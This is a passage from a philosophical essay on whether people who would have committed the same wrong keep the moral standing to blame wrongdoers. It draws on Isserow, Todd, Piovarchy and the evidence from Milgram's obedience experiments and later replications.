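Zimmerman's supporters can still say that it is unfair to blame Judge Actual more, because he did not choose to be the one who faced temptation. Hanna and Hartman both reply that it is fair to judge people by what they freely do, as long as the same standard applies to everyone. Hanna adds that opportunities to behave well or badly need not be distributed equally. If one person happens to walk past a drowning baby and so gets the chance to be a hero, nobody else has a complaint. This reply will not persuade someone who thinks a fair standard must take account of what people would have done. But it shows that fairness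 alone cannot settle the question, because the two sides disagree about what a fair standard should measure.

### Losing standing without being guilty

Judge Counterfactual may lack the standing to blame Judge Actual even if he is less blameworthy. Rivera López (2017) argues in *The fragility of our moral standing to blame* that standing is more resistant to luck than philosophers often take blameworthiness to be, so people can justifiably blame each other in fewer cases than they might expect. On this view, Judge Counterfactual owes nobody an apology and nobody should punish him, but he lacks the standing to condemn a colleague for taking a bribe.

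This weaker claim avoids the worst objections. Jan need not resent Charles. Charles would only have to refrain from criticising a neighbour who lost his job and gambled away his family's savings. It also no longer matters that there are infinitely many wrongs a person might have committed, because those wrongs don't add to the person's guilt.

They still add up to a long list of people whom one may not blame. Jenny could not be indignant at collaborators, nor the emigrant at the officer. Isserow finds this hard to believe, because the emigrant may never have believed in Aryan superiority or shown any ill will towards Jewish people, and it would be more troubling if he heard about the camps and felt no anger. In *Situationism, subjunctive hypocrisy and standing to blame*, Piovarchy (2023) accepts a similarly unwelcome result. He thinks that the people who obeyed orders in Stanley Milgram's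 obedience experiments are blameworthy, but that most of us lack the standing to blame them.

The weaker claim also has less support than the stronger one. If luck can make one judge more blameworthy than the other, the fact that only luck separates them does not show that they have the same standing. Defenders of the weaker claim need to explain why luck matters to blameworthiness but not to standing. They might say that standing depends on what a critic values, or on whether he is a better person than the one he blames.

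### The argument from commitment

Todd gives the explanation based on values, using an exchange between Smith and Jones. In the version that Isserow discusses, Jones has cheated on his partner and Smith blames him. Jones retorts that Smith would have done the same given the opportunity. Todd observes that Smith cannot just reply, "Sure I would have – but so what?" He has to deny the charge, or at least say that nobody knows it to be true.

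Todd concludes that what Smith would have done is relevant, but only because of what makes it true:

1. A critic has the standing to blame only if he is committed to the values that condemn the act.
2. Whether he is committed depends on his present character, including dispositions that he has never acted on.
3. Smith would have cheated in Jones's situation because he is not committed to fidelity.
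4. Smith therefore lacks the standing to blame Jones.

This makes the Symmetry View less mysterious. Smith lacks standing because of a fault he has now, not because of an affair that never happened. Saying that he would have had the affair is a way of describing that fault.

The argument also explains why some facts about what critics would have done do not matter. Jones might say that Smith would have turned out just like him with the same upbringing. Todd replies that Jones's upbringing may make him less culpable but does not affect Smith's present values. Jones might also say that Smith would have cheated if he had been as corrupt as Jones. That is true, but Smith can answer that he is not that corrupt.

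The first premise is the commitment account. The second is harder to support with the adultery case than it first appears. Jones presumably has some reason for thinking that Smith would have cheated. Isserow suggests that Smith may have seriously considered an affair, come close to having one, or treated the matter lightly whenever it came up. But then Smith has already shown a lack of commitment, and Isserow would call him an ordinary hypocrite. To test the premise, we have to imagine a Smith who has always been faithful, has never been tempted, and sincerely thinks adultery is wrong. It is much less obvious that this Smith has to keep quiet.

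Piovarchy gives a reason to count even a disposition that has never shown itself against a person's standing. If blame signals a commitment, the signal is honest only if the person blaming has that commitment, and sincerely believing that he has it is not enough. The emigrant may believe he would have joined the resistance, but anyone who relied on his indignation in choosing allies would be making a mistake. This is a good reason to be careful about trusting him, but less clearly a reason to deny that he is entitled to his anger, particularly if he never expresses it.

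The third premise infers what Smith values from what he would have done, and this inference does not always hold. Suppose that a friend of Jimmy's makes the same promise, drives past the McDonald's and goes in. Jimmy would have gone in too had he driven past, but he goes out of his way to avoid the temptation, which suggests that he cares about keeping his word. Charles would gamble away his savings in despair, and Hartman allows that this could be out of character for him. Neither man's hypothetical failure shows that he is indifferent to the value he would have failed to act on.

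Todd's minimum requirements for commitment to a value, endorsement and some motivation, make the problem worse. Jimmy and Charles clearly meet them, and the emigrant probably does too. Todd could set a higher standard, on which people are committed to a value only if they would uphold it under the pressure that the wrongdoer faced. That would disqualify the emigrant, but also Jimmy, despite all his trouble. The appeal to values would also add nothing, because any critic who would have done the same would automatically count as uncommitted.

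So the argument from commitment is most convincing against a critic who would have done wrong because he does not care much. It gives little reason to silence a critic who cares but would have been too weak or frightened to do the right thing. The Symmetry View, as Isserow defines it, covers both kinds of critic.

The difference between these critics may also explain why Smith's "so what?" sounds so bad. A man who gave this dismissive answer would seem not to mind that he is disposed to betray his partner. If he said instead that he might well have done the same, and would have deserved the same anger, his blame would be easier to accept. That fits the view of Fritz and Miller, who care whether a critic would blame himself as readily as he blames others.

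### The argument from superiority

Rivera López explains the irrelevance of luck differently. He thinks that someone who blames another person communicates that he is morally superior to that person, and that he has no standing if this is false. His argument, which Isserow quotes and criticises, can be set out like this:

1. To have the standing to blame someone, one must be morally superior to that person in some specific respect.
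2. Superiority is a trait of character, which consists in being the kind of person who acts in certain ways in certain circumstances.
3. A critic who would have acted as the wrongdoer did is therefore not superior in that respect.
4. Such a critic lacks the standing to blame the wrongdoer.

If the first two premises are true, luck makes no difference, just as an untested coward is no braver than a man who ran away. One could reject the second premise and compare people's records instead, as on the relative views that Snedegar describes. Judge Counterfactual would then count as superior, but it would be strange to call him that when his only advantage is that nobody has tried to bribe him.

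The first premise is more doubtful. Rivera López accepts that the worse a person's character is, the fewer things he may blame others for, and that a serial killer may blame people for almost nothing. Isserow suspects that he is really requiring critics to be better people overall. She replies with the example of Omar Little, a character in the television series *The Wire* who robs drug dealers and has killed many people. Stringer Bell, a senior gang member, breaks the rival gangs' Sunday truce by ordering an attack on Omar while Omar is taking his grandmother to church. Omar is enraged, and his anger does not seem out of place. It even helps to show how serious the offence was, because people tend to take a deeply flawed person's anger at an act as a sign that the act was truly unacceptable, and do not discount it because of his other crimes.

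Omar is a good counterexample to the idea that a critic has to be better overall. He is a weaker counterexample to the premise as stated, which requires only that the critic be better in a specific respect. As far as the story goes, Omar is better than Stringer in one such respect, because he respects the Sunday truce and Stringer does not.

Isserow's other example challenges this narrower requirement. Carl and Cara are both committed environmentalists, but Cara gives more time and money to the cause and is readier to go without luxuries for it. Neither usually smokes, but one day Cara does and carelessly throws the butt out of a car window. Carl blames her. He could admit that she is a better environmentalist than he is, and even say that one expects the occasional lapse from lesser mortals like himself, but that Cara of all people should have known better. This admission does not seem to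 weaken his blame, and his humility makes him look better. So Carl can blame Cara without claiming to be more committed to the environment than she is.

Rivera López could answer that Carl is superior in a still more specific respect, because he would not have thrown the butt. Isserow does not say whether Carl would have thrown it, and if he would not, the example is compatible with the Symmetry View. But on this answer, being superior to Cara means only being someone who would not have done what she did. The first premise then becomes the claim that a critic has standing only if he would have acted differently, which the argument was supposed to prove.

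There is probably some truth in the idea that to blame someone is to claim superiority over them. Reis-Dennis thinks that righteous indignation involves looking down on someone, and a critic who would have done the same is no better than the person they criticise. But people can be angry without looking down on anyone. The traveller's friend promised to collect her from the airport and did not come. Suppose that she is exactly as reliable as he is and would have let him down in the same way. She is then no better than he is, even at keeping this kind of promise. But she is still the one who was left at the airport, and it is hard to believe that she has no right to be annoyed with him.

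## The reply that only faults actually shown count

If the Symmetry View were true, very many people would lose the right to complain, including the traveller whose friend left her at the airport. This is Isserow's main reason for rejecting it. She defends the Asymmetry View, which holds that a critic loses the standing to blame only through a fault he has actually shown. On this view, Owen may not blame Olivia for littering, but Sam may blame Sally, even though he would have thrown the cigarette butt too.

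### How many critics would lose their standing

Isserow calls subjunctive hypocrisy corrosive. If it removed standing, as the Symmetry View holds, hardly anyone could blame even the worst wrongdoers, because the emigrant to Argentina, who would have failed as the camp officer did, is not unusual. Milgram's experiments suggest that ordinary people will do dreadful things under the right pressure. Hannah Arendt, who reported on the trial of the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann in Jerusalem, thought the trouble with him was that so many people were like him.

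Isserow accepts that people today, having learned from history, would probably not follow the Nazis. But the officer was unprepared for the test he faced, so the fair comparison is with a test for which people today are equally unprepared. She cannot describe that test, since she would be unprepared for it too. Her claim is therefore hard to refute or support. A defender of the Symmetry View can grant that everyone has some undiscovered weakness and still doubt that most people are weakly committed to the values by which we condemn the camps.

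Her argument is stronger for everyday wrongs. Most people are prone to walk past a beggar, betray a friend when tempted, or lie to a loved one to avoid a quarrel, and whether they do depends greatly on the situations they happen to face. On the Symmetry View, a man who has never lied to his wife, because they have had nothing to quarrel about, may have no standing to resent her lies to him.

The Symmetry View also makes no exception for victims. It implies that a prisoner lacks the standing to resent his guards if he is so timid that he would have obeyed the same orders in their place. Few people would accept that conclusion. Isserow does not discuss such a case.

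She thinks hidden weaknesses bear on a person's character. She cites a survey in which 81 per cent of respondents said their view of a friend's character would change if they learned that the friend would treat them badly in a flood or a war. She shares that reaction, but believes one can think less of someone without denying that he is entitled to his anger.

### What a critic must have shown

Isserow accepts the commitment account and adds a requirement to it. On her condition, a critic's blame is hypocritical, and he lacks standing, if and only if:

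- he has manifested a lack of commitment to the values that he blames the other person for failing to respect; and
- he remains insufficiently committed to those values.

Isserow takes her notion of commitment from the philosopher Valerie Tiberius. People committed to a value are usually motivated to promote it, think they have reasons to be, and do not drop it whenever it conflicts with something else they want. A loyal friend keeps a secret even when she would enjoy gossiping and her silence annoys other people. This standard is more demanding than Todd's, which requires only endorsement and some motivation. Isserow allows that the emigrant may in fact fall short of it, but denies that an unseen shortfall removes his standing to criticise.

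A critic can show a lack of commitment without doing what he condemns. Suppose that two colleagues both make sexist remarks, and the senior one also passes over a woman for a promotion she clearly deserves. The junior man has never had the power to do that, but Isserow thinks his remarks are enough to deprive him of the standing to blame his colleague for this. This fits Isserow and Klein's earlier view, in *Hypocrisy and Moral Authority* (2017), that hypocrites are people who have undermined their own claim to moral authority, and that there are several ways to do so.

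How much a past fault disqualifies someone from blaming depends on how one describes the value at stake. Isserow describes it broadly for the two colleagues, since both offend against whatever values condemn sexism. She describes it narrowly for Omar Little, the robber in *The Wire*. Omar has killed many people, so he has shown a lack of commitment to human life. Yet she thinks he may blame Stringer Bell for trying to have him killed on a Sunday, because Omar has never offended against the values that protect the Sunday truce. Both verdicts are plausible, but she gives no rule for choosing between broad and narrow descriptions.

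She holds that a person manifests a fault only through what she calls a willing, which means something like a choice, an attempt or a resolution. Planning or resolving to commit a wrong therefore counts, as do wishing someone ill, turning a blind eye, and dismissing other people's efforts to guard against a wrong. A sexist thought that enters someone's head unbidden does not count. She expects some unclear cases, which cast doubt on a critic's standing without removing it.

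Isserow lists indifference to the need to address a wrong among the manifestations, but a person can be indifferent simply because he has never thought about the matter, and then he has not willed anything. If this kind of indifference counts, many of the lucky critics she wants to protect are ordinary hypocrites. Her rule suggests that indifference should count only if the person has noticed the problem and chosen to ignore it.

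### Two girls with the same plan

The rule about willing matters most in an example that Isserow calls Prom Date. Molly and Naomi hear that an unpopular boy is going to ask one of them to the school prom. Each decides to refuse him cruelly and make a spectacle of it. He happens to see Molly first, and she does what she had planned. Naomi then blames Molly for being cruel.

Naomi seems to have no standing, although she has humiliated nobody. Isserow answers this apparent problem for the Asymmetry View by pointing out that Naomi formed the same intention as Molly, and that forming it already showed a lack of commitment to the values that condemn cruelty. Which girl the boy met first affected only the outcomes of their identical decisions. Isserow therefore treats the case as one of resultant luck, which does not give Naomi standing.

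Isserow can treat resultant and circumstantial luck differently because she relies on the view, which Andrew Khoury has defended, that people are responsible for what they will and not for their bodily movements or the effects of those movements. On this view, circumstantial luck can affect what people are responsible for because it can change what they will, but resultant luck cannot because it only affects what happens after they have made their choice.

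The girls may have differed in more than the outcome. Molly could still have relented when the boy stood in front of her, and Naomi never reached that point. Molly may therefore be more blameworthy, since she stuck to a cruel plan when she could see whom it would hurt. But Naomi still lacks the standing to criticise her, because Naomi's own resolution was enough to remove it.

Isserow's rule also covers the shop owners whom Todd used to support the Symmetry View. Sebastian had resolved to steal but found the shop closed. Samuel only wished that he could steal, but if wishing people ill shows a lack of commitment, his wish probably does too. So one can agree with Todd that neither man may be outraged at a shoplifter and still reject the Symmetry View.

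In a second version of Prom Date, neither girl gives the matter any thought beforehand. The boy asks Molly, and she humiliates him. Naomi blames Molly, but would have done the same if he had asked her. Many people will feel that Naomi still lacks standing to blame Molly, although this time she has formed no intention to humiliate him.

Isserow suspects that readers are making assumptions about Naomi's past. A girl who would do such a thing is probably a snob or a bully, and if so, she has already shown her lack of commitment in other ways. Readers have to imagine a Naomi who has never felt disdain for unpopular classmates, and Isserow thinks it is then much less clear that she has lost her standing.

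The point about the intuition is fair, but this Naomi is hard to make sense of. If she has never felt disdain for anyone, it is puzzling why she would humiliate a boy for asking her to a dance. She might panic or play to an audience, but then her cruelty would come from nerves or a wish to please, and it would be weaker evidence of whether she cares how people treat him. The less we can learn about her from her past, the weaker our grounds for thinking she lacks the commitment.

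### The husband who would have cheated

Isserow's other test case removes any uncertainty about what the critic would have done. Adam discovers that his wife, Amy, has been cheating on him. He has never fantasised about adultery and has turned down an opportunity for it. While they are arguing, a stranger introduces himself as the Possible Worlds Surveyor, who can see how people would have behaved if things had gone differently. He reports that in the nearest world where Adam faces a temptation like Amy's, Adam cheats on her.

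Isserow thinks Adam may still blame Amy. The news might make him a little more forgiving, since it is some evidence that the temptation was hard to resist, but he is still entitled to be angry.

This is convincing about Adam, but two features of the story favour him. Amy has wronged him personally, and people are reluctant to tell the injured party that he may not complain. He has also turned down an affair, which is good evidence that he cares about fidelity. A defender of the commitment account could say that Adam keeps his standing because he is committed to fidelity, though not enough to withstand every temptation. On that view, the example counts against the idea that what Adam would have done settles whether he may criticise Amy, but it does not show that a lack of commitment must appear in someone's conduct before it affects their standing.

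A better test would be a husband who does not care about fidelity and has stayed faithful because nobody has ever shown an interest in him. Suppose he is indignant about a neighbour's affair, and the Surveyor tells him that he would have had one too. If he shrugs, he has now shown his indifference, and on Isserow's view he loses his standing from that moment. If the news appals him, he seems to care more than the story supposed. A critic who knows that he lacks the commitment but has still not shown it is therefore difficult to find. The two views differ mainly over critics who do not know that they lack it.

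Adam might also have a clean record because he takes more care than Amy to avoid temptation. Isserow thinks this makes Adam's standing even clearer, and that what he would do if his precautions failed is hardly relevant. The same goes for Hanna's Jimmy, who keeps away from the McDonald's. It would be perverse if guarding against a known weakness gave a man no more standing than doing nothing about it.

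But people also avoid temptation for other reasons. A husband might take the same precautions as Adam and stay away from parties, but only because he is afraid his wife would find out if anything happened. He may not care about fidelity at all. On Isserow's view he keeps his standing as long as he has never willed anything disloyal, while on Todd's he loses it because his motive has nothing to do with valuing fidelity. Todd's verdict seems better. So the case of the careful critic is a strong counterexample to the Symmetry View as Isserow defines it, but it doesn't support her view over one based on actual commitment.

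### Why showing the fault should matter

Isserow anticipates the complaint that her distinction is arbitrary. If Owen lacks standing because he does not care enough about litter, and Sam cares just as little, it is odd that Sam keeps his standing merely because he has never shown his lack of care.

Part of her answer is that the line gives the right verdicts about cases such as Omar's and avoids the corrosive result. That is a reason to accept the line, but it does not explain it. She also mentions Maria Alvarez's work on character traits. Alvarez argues that a person must have acted generously to be generous, whereas a glass can be fragile without ever breaking. Isserow does not claim that commitment works in the same way, and it might not help her if it did. Someone who has never been tested would not count as uncommitted, but he might not count as committed either, and on Todd's account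 a critic needs to be committed.

Other explanations of hypocrisy support the line better than the commitment account does. Upadhyaya wants critics to discuss their failings, which in the standard cases are things they have done, and Sam has done nothing he could be refusing to discuss. Reis-Dennis likewise starts from a critic's own bad behaviour. On both approaches, a person's conduct matters in itself, not only as a sign of what he values. Someone drawn to the Asymmetry View might do better to adopt one of these explanations than to add a condition to Todd's.

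One might also suspect that the line between faults shown and faults not shown only reflects a lack of evidence. Nobody can see other people's untested dispositions, so critics get the benefit of the doubt until their actions reveal a fault. Isserow replies with the case of the Surveyor, whose report removes the doubt, yet Adam still seems entitled to his anger.

Yaure would not regard the suspicion as an objection. He thinks a critic's record matters only as evidence of whether the blame is accurate and proportionate. In one of his examples, a man who habitually berates waiters, and feels no remorse about it, blames a friend for doing it once. His anger implies that her single outburst was worse than his whole habit. Yaure can treat the Surveyor's report the same way. If it shows that Adam has underestimated the temptation, Adam should blame Amy less, which is roughly what Isserow concedes.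 This would correct how much he blames her without calling his right to blame her into question.

Piovarchy's signalling theory suggests another use for the lack of evidence. If the rule against hypocritical blame exists to keep blame reliable, people must be able to apply it, and they could seldom apply a rule about hidden dispositions. This would be a reason to count only faults actually shown, even in the rare case where somebody knows the hidden facts. Piovarchy does not make this argument. One weakness is that a critic who secretly lacks the commitment still sends a false signal, so anyone who found out would have some reason to object.

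### Whether the untested get off too lightly

The Asymmetry View also seems to reward people for having had an easy life. Suppose a man takes in his elderly father and sometimes shouts at him, while his sister lives abroad and telephones on Sundays. She would shout just as often if she had to do the caring. On Isserow's view, she has the standing to blame her brother as long as she has never shown a lack of concern for their father. If his outbursts show that he is not committed enough to treating people patiently, he would lack the standing to blame her for the same thing, which he could understandably find galling.

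Isserow accepts that, on her view, standing depends partly on luck. Some people get more opportunities for heroism and cowardice than others, but she does not think it follows that people who never had such opportunities should lose their standing. The sister deserves no praise for her patience, since it has never been tested, but she keeps the entitlement to criticise that everyone starts with.

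There may still be something wrong with how she blames him. In *Situational Dependence and Blame's Arrow*, Isserow (2024) turns from standing to procedural norms, arguing that people are bad at noticing the circumstances that partly excuse others, and so tend to blame them on inadequate evidence and more harshly than they deserve. The sister has probably never imagined a fourth night without sleep. Her brother can fairly object that she does not know what she is talking about, and this accounts for most of what is galling in the case. He could not object in this way to a sister who understood exactly how hard his life was and blamed him in proportion, though he would also have less to complain about.

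### How a critic regains standing

A critic who has shown a fault can recover his standing by changing, because Isserow holds that he lacks it only while he remains insufficiently committed to the relevant values. If the colleague who made sexist remarks has spent the past year earnestly attending seminars on sexual harassment, Isserow thinks we may want to say that he can blame others for sexism again. His record is the same, but he now gives those values a proper place among his priorities.

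It is less clear whether someone who has reformed must prove it before he regains the standing to criticise others. Piovarchy imagines a man who cheats on his spouse, is overcome with guilt, and by the next day is extremely committed to fidelity. On a literal reading of Isserow's condition, he regains his standing at once. Piovarchy thinks that if standing depends on the commitment people have shown, the man must first show that he has changed, for instance by being faithful for a long time, expressing remorse and repairing the harm. Yaure's wording of the non-hypocrisy condition falls somewhere between these two positions, since it requires a critic to have made adequate efforts to correct the fault.

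Piovarchy's requirement matches how most people would react to a man who cheated on Monday and condemned another adulterer on Wednesday. But some of that reaction is surely disbelief that he has changed. People rarely change overnight, and the man himself has little reason to be confident that he has. If the Surveyor could confirm that the change was real and permanent, the man's anger would seem less out of place, even if his wife thought he should attend to other things first. The remaining disagreement would be about reputation, which Todd was right to separate from standing.

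### Whether the corrosive result is a discovery

Some philosophers accept the result that Isserow finds unacceptable. Piovarchy, for example, thinks that most people lack the standing to blame Milgram's obedient subjects. One could see this result as a discovery about blame rather than an objection to the theory that led to it. Isserow admits that the choice between these views may come down to philosophical taste.

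Isserow's own view may deny standing to more people than she would like. She suspects that people who lack commitment to a value usually show it somehow, and she uses this to reassure readers that few real hypocrites would escape. But if most people lack sufficient commitment to the values that condemn grave wrongs, and such a lack seldom stays hidden, then most people have already shown it and would lack standing on the Asymmetry View as well. Her objection to the Symmetry View therefore requires these faults to be common but mostly hidden. She acknowledges that, without evidence about how often the faults come out, nobody can say how many critics would keep their standing on her view.

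The two views may differ little over everyday wrongs. Nearly every adult has told a convenient lie, so on either view most people may blame liars only if they themselves are now sufficiently committed to honesty. The Asymmetry View makes more difference for grave wrongs that few people ever have the chance to commit.

In his later work on signalling, Piovarchy replies to Isserow that her example of the emigrant leaves out how quickly he would have become a Nazi. If he would willingly have joined the day after missing his ship to Argentina, he already lacks the commitment, and his outrage at the news from Germany is open to criticism. But he would far more likely have joined only after years of propaganda. In that case his values would have changed first, and since they have not changed in Argentina, his outrage honestly reflects the values he has. Piovarchy concludes that his verdict about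 Milgram's subjects does not imply that most people lack the standing to blame Nazis.

This is the best reply to the corrosiveness objection, because it lets standing depend on actual commitment without disqualifying nearly everyone from criticising others. Isserow tries to rule the reply out by stipulating that the emigrant is already susceptible to corrupt authorities. Piovarchy answers that "susceptible" is too vague, and that the authorities Isserow describes would corrupt the emigrant by changing what he values.

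But authorities also frighten people, and a frightened man may obey on the first day, hating what he does, without any change in his values. Whether he was committed enough then depends partly on what he would have suffered for refusing. Part of Piovarchy's reason for inferring that Milgram's subjects lacked commitment is that they would have lost very little by refusing. He could not draw the same conclusion about an emigrant who would have obeyed only to save his life.

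## Knowing what one would have done

On the Symmetry View, and often on the commitment account, a critic's standing depends on what he would have done in the wrongdoer's place. This is hard to find out, and the question has no definite meaning until someone specifies what counts as being in the wrongdoer's place.

### What "the same circumstances" means

Ruth, a junior accountant, signs off a company's accounts late one night. One figure looks odd to her, but her manager tells her to stop fussing and sign. A month later the company collapses, and the figure turns out to have concealed a fraud. Daniel, an accountant at another firm, is indignant with her. Would he have signed in her place?

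If Daniel imagines facing the late hour and the impatient manager with everything he knows now, he will certainly conclude that he would have refused, because he knows about the fraud. Ruth didn't know about it, so the comparison is unfair to her, though easy to make. Isserow notes that people often credit others with knowledge that only they themselves have.

If Daniel had only the information Ruth had, an odd figure and a senior colleague's assurance, he could be much less sure that he would have refused to sign. He might still say that he would have queried the figure, because his first boss praised juniors for asking questions. But Ruth trained in an office where people learned not to question managers, and she grew up in a house where children did not answer back. With her training and upbringing, Daniel would probably have signed. However, a Daniel with a different childhood and career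 might have different values, so we can learn little from his conduct about what the actual Daniel cares about.

One could go further and imagine Daniel with Ruth's character as well, including her timidity and her liking for a quiet life. He would then sign, as anybody would, because he would no longer differ from her in any way. But this makes the claim that he would have signed trivial, since the same is true of every critic and every wrongdoer.

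To judge a critic's standing, it is most useful to ask what he would have done under the wrongdoer's pressures and with the wrongdoer's information, but with his own training and character. This test is imperfect because training is partly information. Daniel's training may have taught him that figures of this kind often hide fraud. If he would have refused only because he knew that, his refusal would not show that he cares more about honest accounts than Ruth does.

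The same problem arises with Milgram's obedience experiments. People who know about them would probably refuse to give the shocks, so Isserow again prefers to imagine an equally hard test that would catch them unprepared. But knowing about the experiments may help people in other situations too. *Situationism and Agency* defends the optimistic view that people who know how situations influence them are better able to resist. If that is right, a critic who has learned from the experiments has changed a little, and it would be wrong to ignore the change when asking what he would do.

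### What Milgram's subjects did

Milgram, a social psychologist at Yale, advertised in the New Haven papers for volunteers and told them he was studying memory and learning. Russell (2024), in *Stanley Milgram's Obedience Studies*, describes the best-known version. A rigged draw made the volunteer the "teacher" and an actor the "learner". The teacher watched the experimenter strap the learner into a chair in the next room, and heard the learner mention a mild heart condition. The teacher then sat at a machine with 30 switches, from 15 to 450 volts, and had to press the next one each time the learner gave a wrong answer.

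The shocks were fake, and the learner's protests came from a tape. The learner complained about his heart at 150 volts, refused to go on at 300, and fell silent after 345. When the teacher resisted, the experimenter used four set replies, from "Please continue" up to "You have no other choice, you must go on". Milgram counted a teacher as obedient only if he pressed the last switch three times.

*Milgram Revisited* (Smeulers, 2020) reports that the experts Milgram consulted beforehand expected no more than one or two per cent of participants to give the highest shock. In the first experiment he reported, 26 of 40 did, according to Scientific American's *Rethinking the Infamous Milgram Experiment in Authoritarian Times*. The rate was the same, 65 per cent, in the version where the learner mentioned a heart condition.

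Other versions of Milgram's experiment produced very different rates, so whether most people would have obeyed depends on the version. When the teacher had to push the learner's hand on to a shock plate, 30 per cent obeyed, and when two experimenters disagreed about whether to continue, everyone stopped. *Engaged followership and toxic science* reports that 48 per cent of Milgram's subjects obeyed in commercial premises in Bridgeport, and 20 per cent when the experimenter had no academic affiliation. In *Meta-Milgram*, Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014) pooled 21 conditions with 740 subjects and found an overall rate of 43.6 per cent.

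Modern ethics rules make it very difficult to repeat Milgram's experiment in full. In 2009 the psychologist Jerry Burger published a partial replication, in which he stopped everyone at the 150-volt point. The economics site Econlib (2017) reports that he chose this point because 79 per cent of the subjects who went past it in Milgram's experiment continued to the end. Burger recruited 70 adults. FORRT's *Obedience to Authority*, a teaching resource on replication, reports that 70 per cent of subjects in his basic version were ready to continue past 150 volts, against 82.5 per cent in Milgram's comparable condition. If Milgram's 79 per cent also held for Burger's subjects, about 55 per cent of them would have reached 450 volts.

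More recent results are at least as high. In *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, Grzyb and Dolinski (2025) found that 36 of 40 people in the standard role pressed all ten switches up to 150 volts. Another 2025 experiment, listed in FORRT's *Replicating Milgram*, found obedience close to Milgram's levels, and neither the location of the study nor how the researchers framed it made a significant difference. That fits poorly with the drop Milgram saw in Bridgeport and suggests that nobody yet knows exactly which features of the situation matter.

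### What the archives changed

Since the mid-1990s researchers have been able to read Milgram's papers and listen to his tapes, and his reputation has suffered. Russell reports that the first 600 subjects went home believing they had given somebody real shocks. Milgram also never published a condition in which the learner was a friend or relative of the teacher. Only 15 per cent of teachers in that condition continued to the end.

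Some criticisms of Milgram's experiments bear on how hard it was for subjects to refuse. Gina Perry, who studied the tapes, heard the experimenter go off script and invent new ways to press people, and she thought it sounded more like bullying than obedience. Kaposi (2021), in *Please continue*, examined 140 recorded sessions and found almost no aggressive coercion. "Please continue" was by far the most common prod and nearly always worked, whereas subjects tended to walk out when the experimenter argued with them. Kaposi still thinks they were under pressure, because the experimenter wore them down by using the phrase to dismiss every worry they raised.

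Other critics doubt that the subjects believed the shocks were real. Matthew Hollander and Jason Turowetz listened to 91 interviews that the experimenter held immediately after the sessions, 46 of them with obedient subjects. Most of the subjects expressed doubt that anyone had been seriously harmed, according to the British Psychological Society. But Laura Niemi, Edouard Machery and John Doris reanalysed Milgram's data for Scientific American's *Milgram’s Infamous Shock Studies Still Hold Lessons for Confronting Authoritarianism*. They found that subjects overwhelmingly said they had believed the shocks were real, and that obedient and disobedient subjects reported similar levels of belief.

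The second finding seems more telling. A man who has just pressed the 450-volt switch has a motive to say he never thought it dangerous, and much less reason to claim falsely that he believed the shocks were real. The two findings are compatible. The experimenter had said the shocks were painful but not dangerous, so a subject could doubt he had done serious harm while believing he was hurting someone.

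The tapes also show that even obedient subjects often failed to follow instructions. Petrova (2026), in *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments*, reports on Kaposi and David Sumeghy's study of 136 sessions. No obedient subject carried out the memory test correctly throughout. On average they broke its rules in 48.4 per cent of the shock sequences, most often by reading out the next question while the learner was screaming. Those who eventually quit had broken the rules in 30.6 per cent of sequences before stopping. Kaposi and Sumeghy suspect that the experimenter's silence about the rule-breaking was itself coercive, but acknowledge that recordings cannot reveal anyone's motives.

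Russell concludes that the experiments were highly unethical but methodologically valid. The later replications support him on the rate of obedience, but the reasons people obeyed are much less certain.

### The argument that most people lack standing

Piovarchy combines these results with Todd's commitment account. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The obedient subjects did something seriously wrong, although they were able to refuse and refusing would have cost them very little. They are therefore blameworthy.
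2. Someone who commits a serious wrong that he could easily have avoided is not sufficiently committed to the values that condemn it.
3. Other researchers have replicated the experiments many times, so most of us would have obeyed too, and for similar reasons.
4. Most of us therefore lack sufficient commitment to those values.
5. A critic who lacks that commitment lacks the standing to blame.
6. At least 80 per cent of us therefore lack the standing to blame the obedient subjects.

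Refusing certainly cost little money. Pigden and Gillet point out in *Milgram, Method and Morality* that the fee was four dollars plus 50 cents for the fare, which most subjects could have handed back without a qualm. But at least some subjects probably found it hard to stop for other reasons. Milgram described a confident businessman who within 20 minutes was close to nervous collapse, and who muttered "Oh God, let's stop it" but went on obeying.

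Piovarchy himself gives a reason to doubt the first step. In *Situationism, capacities and culpability* (2022), he argues that the subjects of many experiments on the power of situations mostly have an excuse. If Milgram's subjects are among them, there is little to blame them for, and the question of who has the standing to blame them hardly arises.

The evidence for the two claims in the third step is unequal. Replications show how many people press the switches, but not why. Of the 46 obedient subjects whose interviews Hollander and Turowetz studied, 11 said without prompting that they had continued because they were convinced the experiment was important. FORRT notes that many subjects tried to help the learner by stressing the right answer or saying it louder. A man who does that seems to care more about the learner than one who reads the next question over the learner's screams, though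 both may end at 450 volts. On Todd's account, standing depends on caring, so we could know exactly how many people would obey and still not know how many lack standing.

The 80 per cent figure also depends on which act the critic condemns. More than 80 per cent of Milgram's subjects in the comparable condition continued after the learner first complained about his heart. About 65 per cent went to the end, at 450 volts, and the estimate from Burger's results is lower. A critic who would have stopped at 300 volts would have done better than most, but he would still have gone on hurting a man who was complaining about his heart. It is unclear whether he may condemn those who went to the end.

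### From a base rate to one critic

Even if the figure of 80 per cent is right, it describes a group and does not identify which members lack standing. If we know nothing else about a critic, it is reasonable to think there is an 80 per cent chance that he lacks standing. Usually we know more, and he certainly does, so the estimate for him may be higher or lower.

A deeper difficulty is that we cannot tell from an obedience rate whether people differ in how likely they are to obey. If 65 per cent obey, perhaps 65 people in every hundred always would and the other 35 never would. Or perhaps all hundred are much alike, and each has a 65 per cent chance of obeying, depending on his mood or on whether he finds the right words at the right moment. Testing each person once gives the same result either way. In the second case, no critic is much less likely to obey than anyone else. If a 65 per cent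 chance of obeying shows a lack of commitment, then everybody lacks it, including the people who happened to refuse.

Still, a high base rate strengthens the wrongdoer's retort. When Smith is accused of being a would-be adulterer, Todd allows him to answer that nobody knows whether he would have cheated. This is a good answer to a wild accusation, but it is much weaker if four people in five would have done the same, because the wrongdoer then has evidence about Smith without knowing anything about him personally.

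A critic who does not know which group he is in has some reason to keep quiet, but that reason can be outweighed. Fritz and Miller treat a lack of standing as only one consideration against blaming, and the mere probability of lacking it should count for less. If it is wrong to blame without standing, it seems reckless to blame when one probably lacks it, much as it is reckless to leave a party with a coat that is probably someone else's. But one can leave a coat until its owner turns up, while a wrong may go unchallenged if everybody waits to be certain. If a hundred critics all keep quiet, the 20 who are entitled to speak say nothing either.

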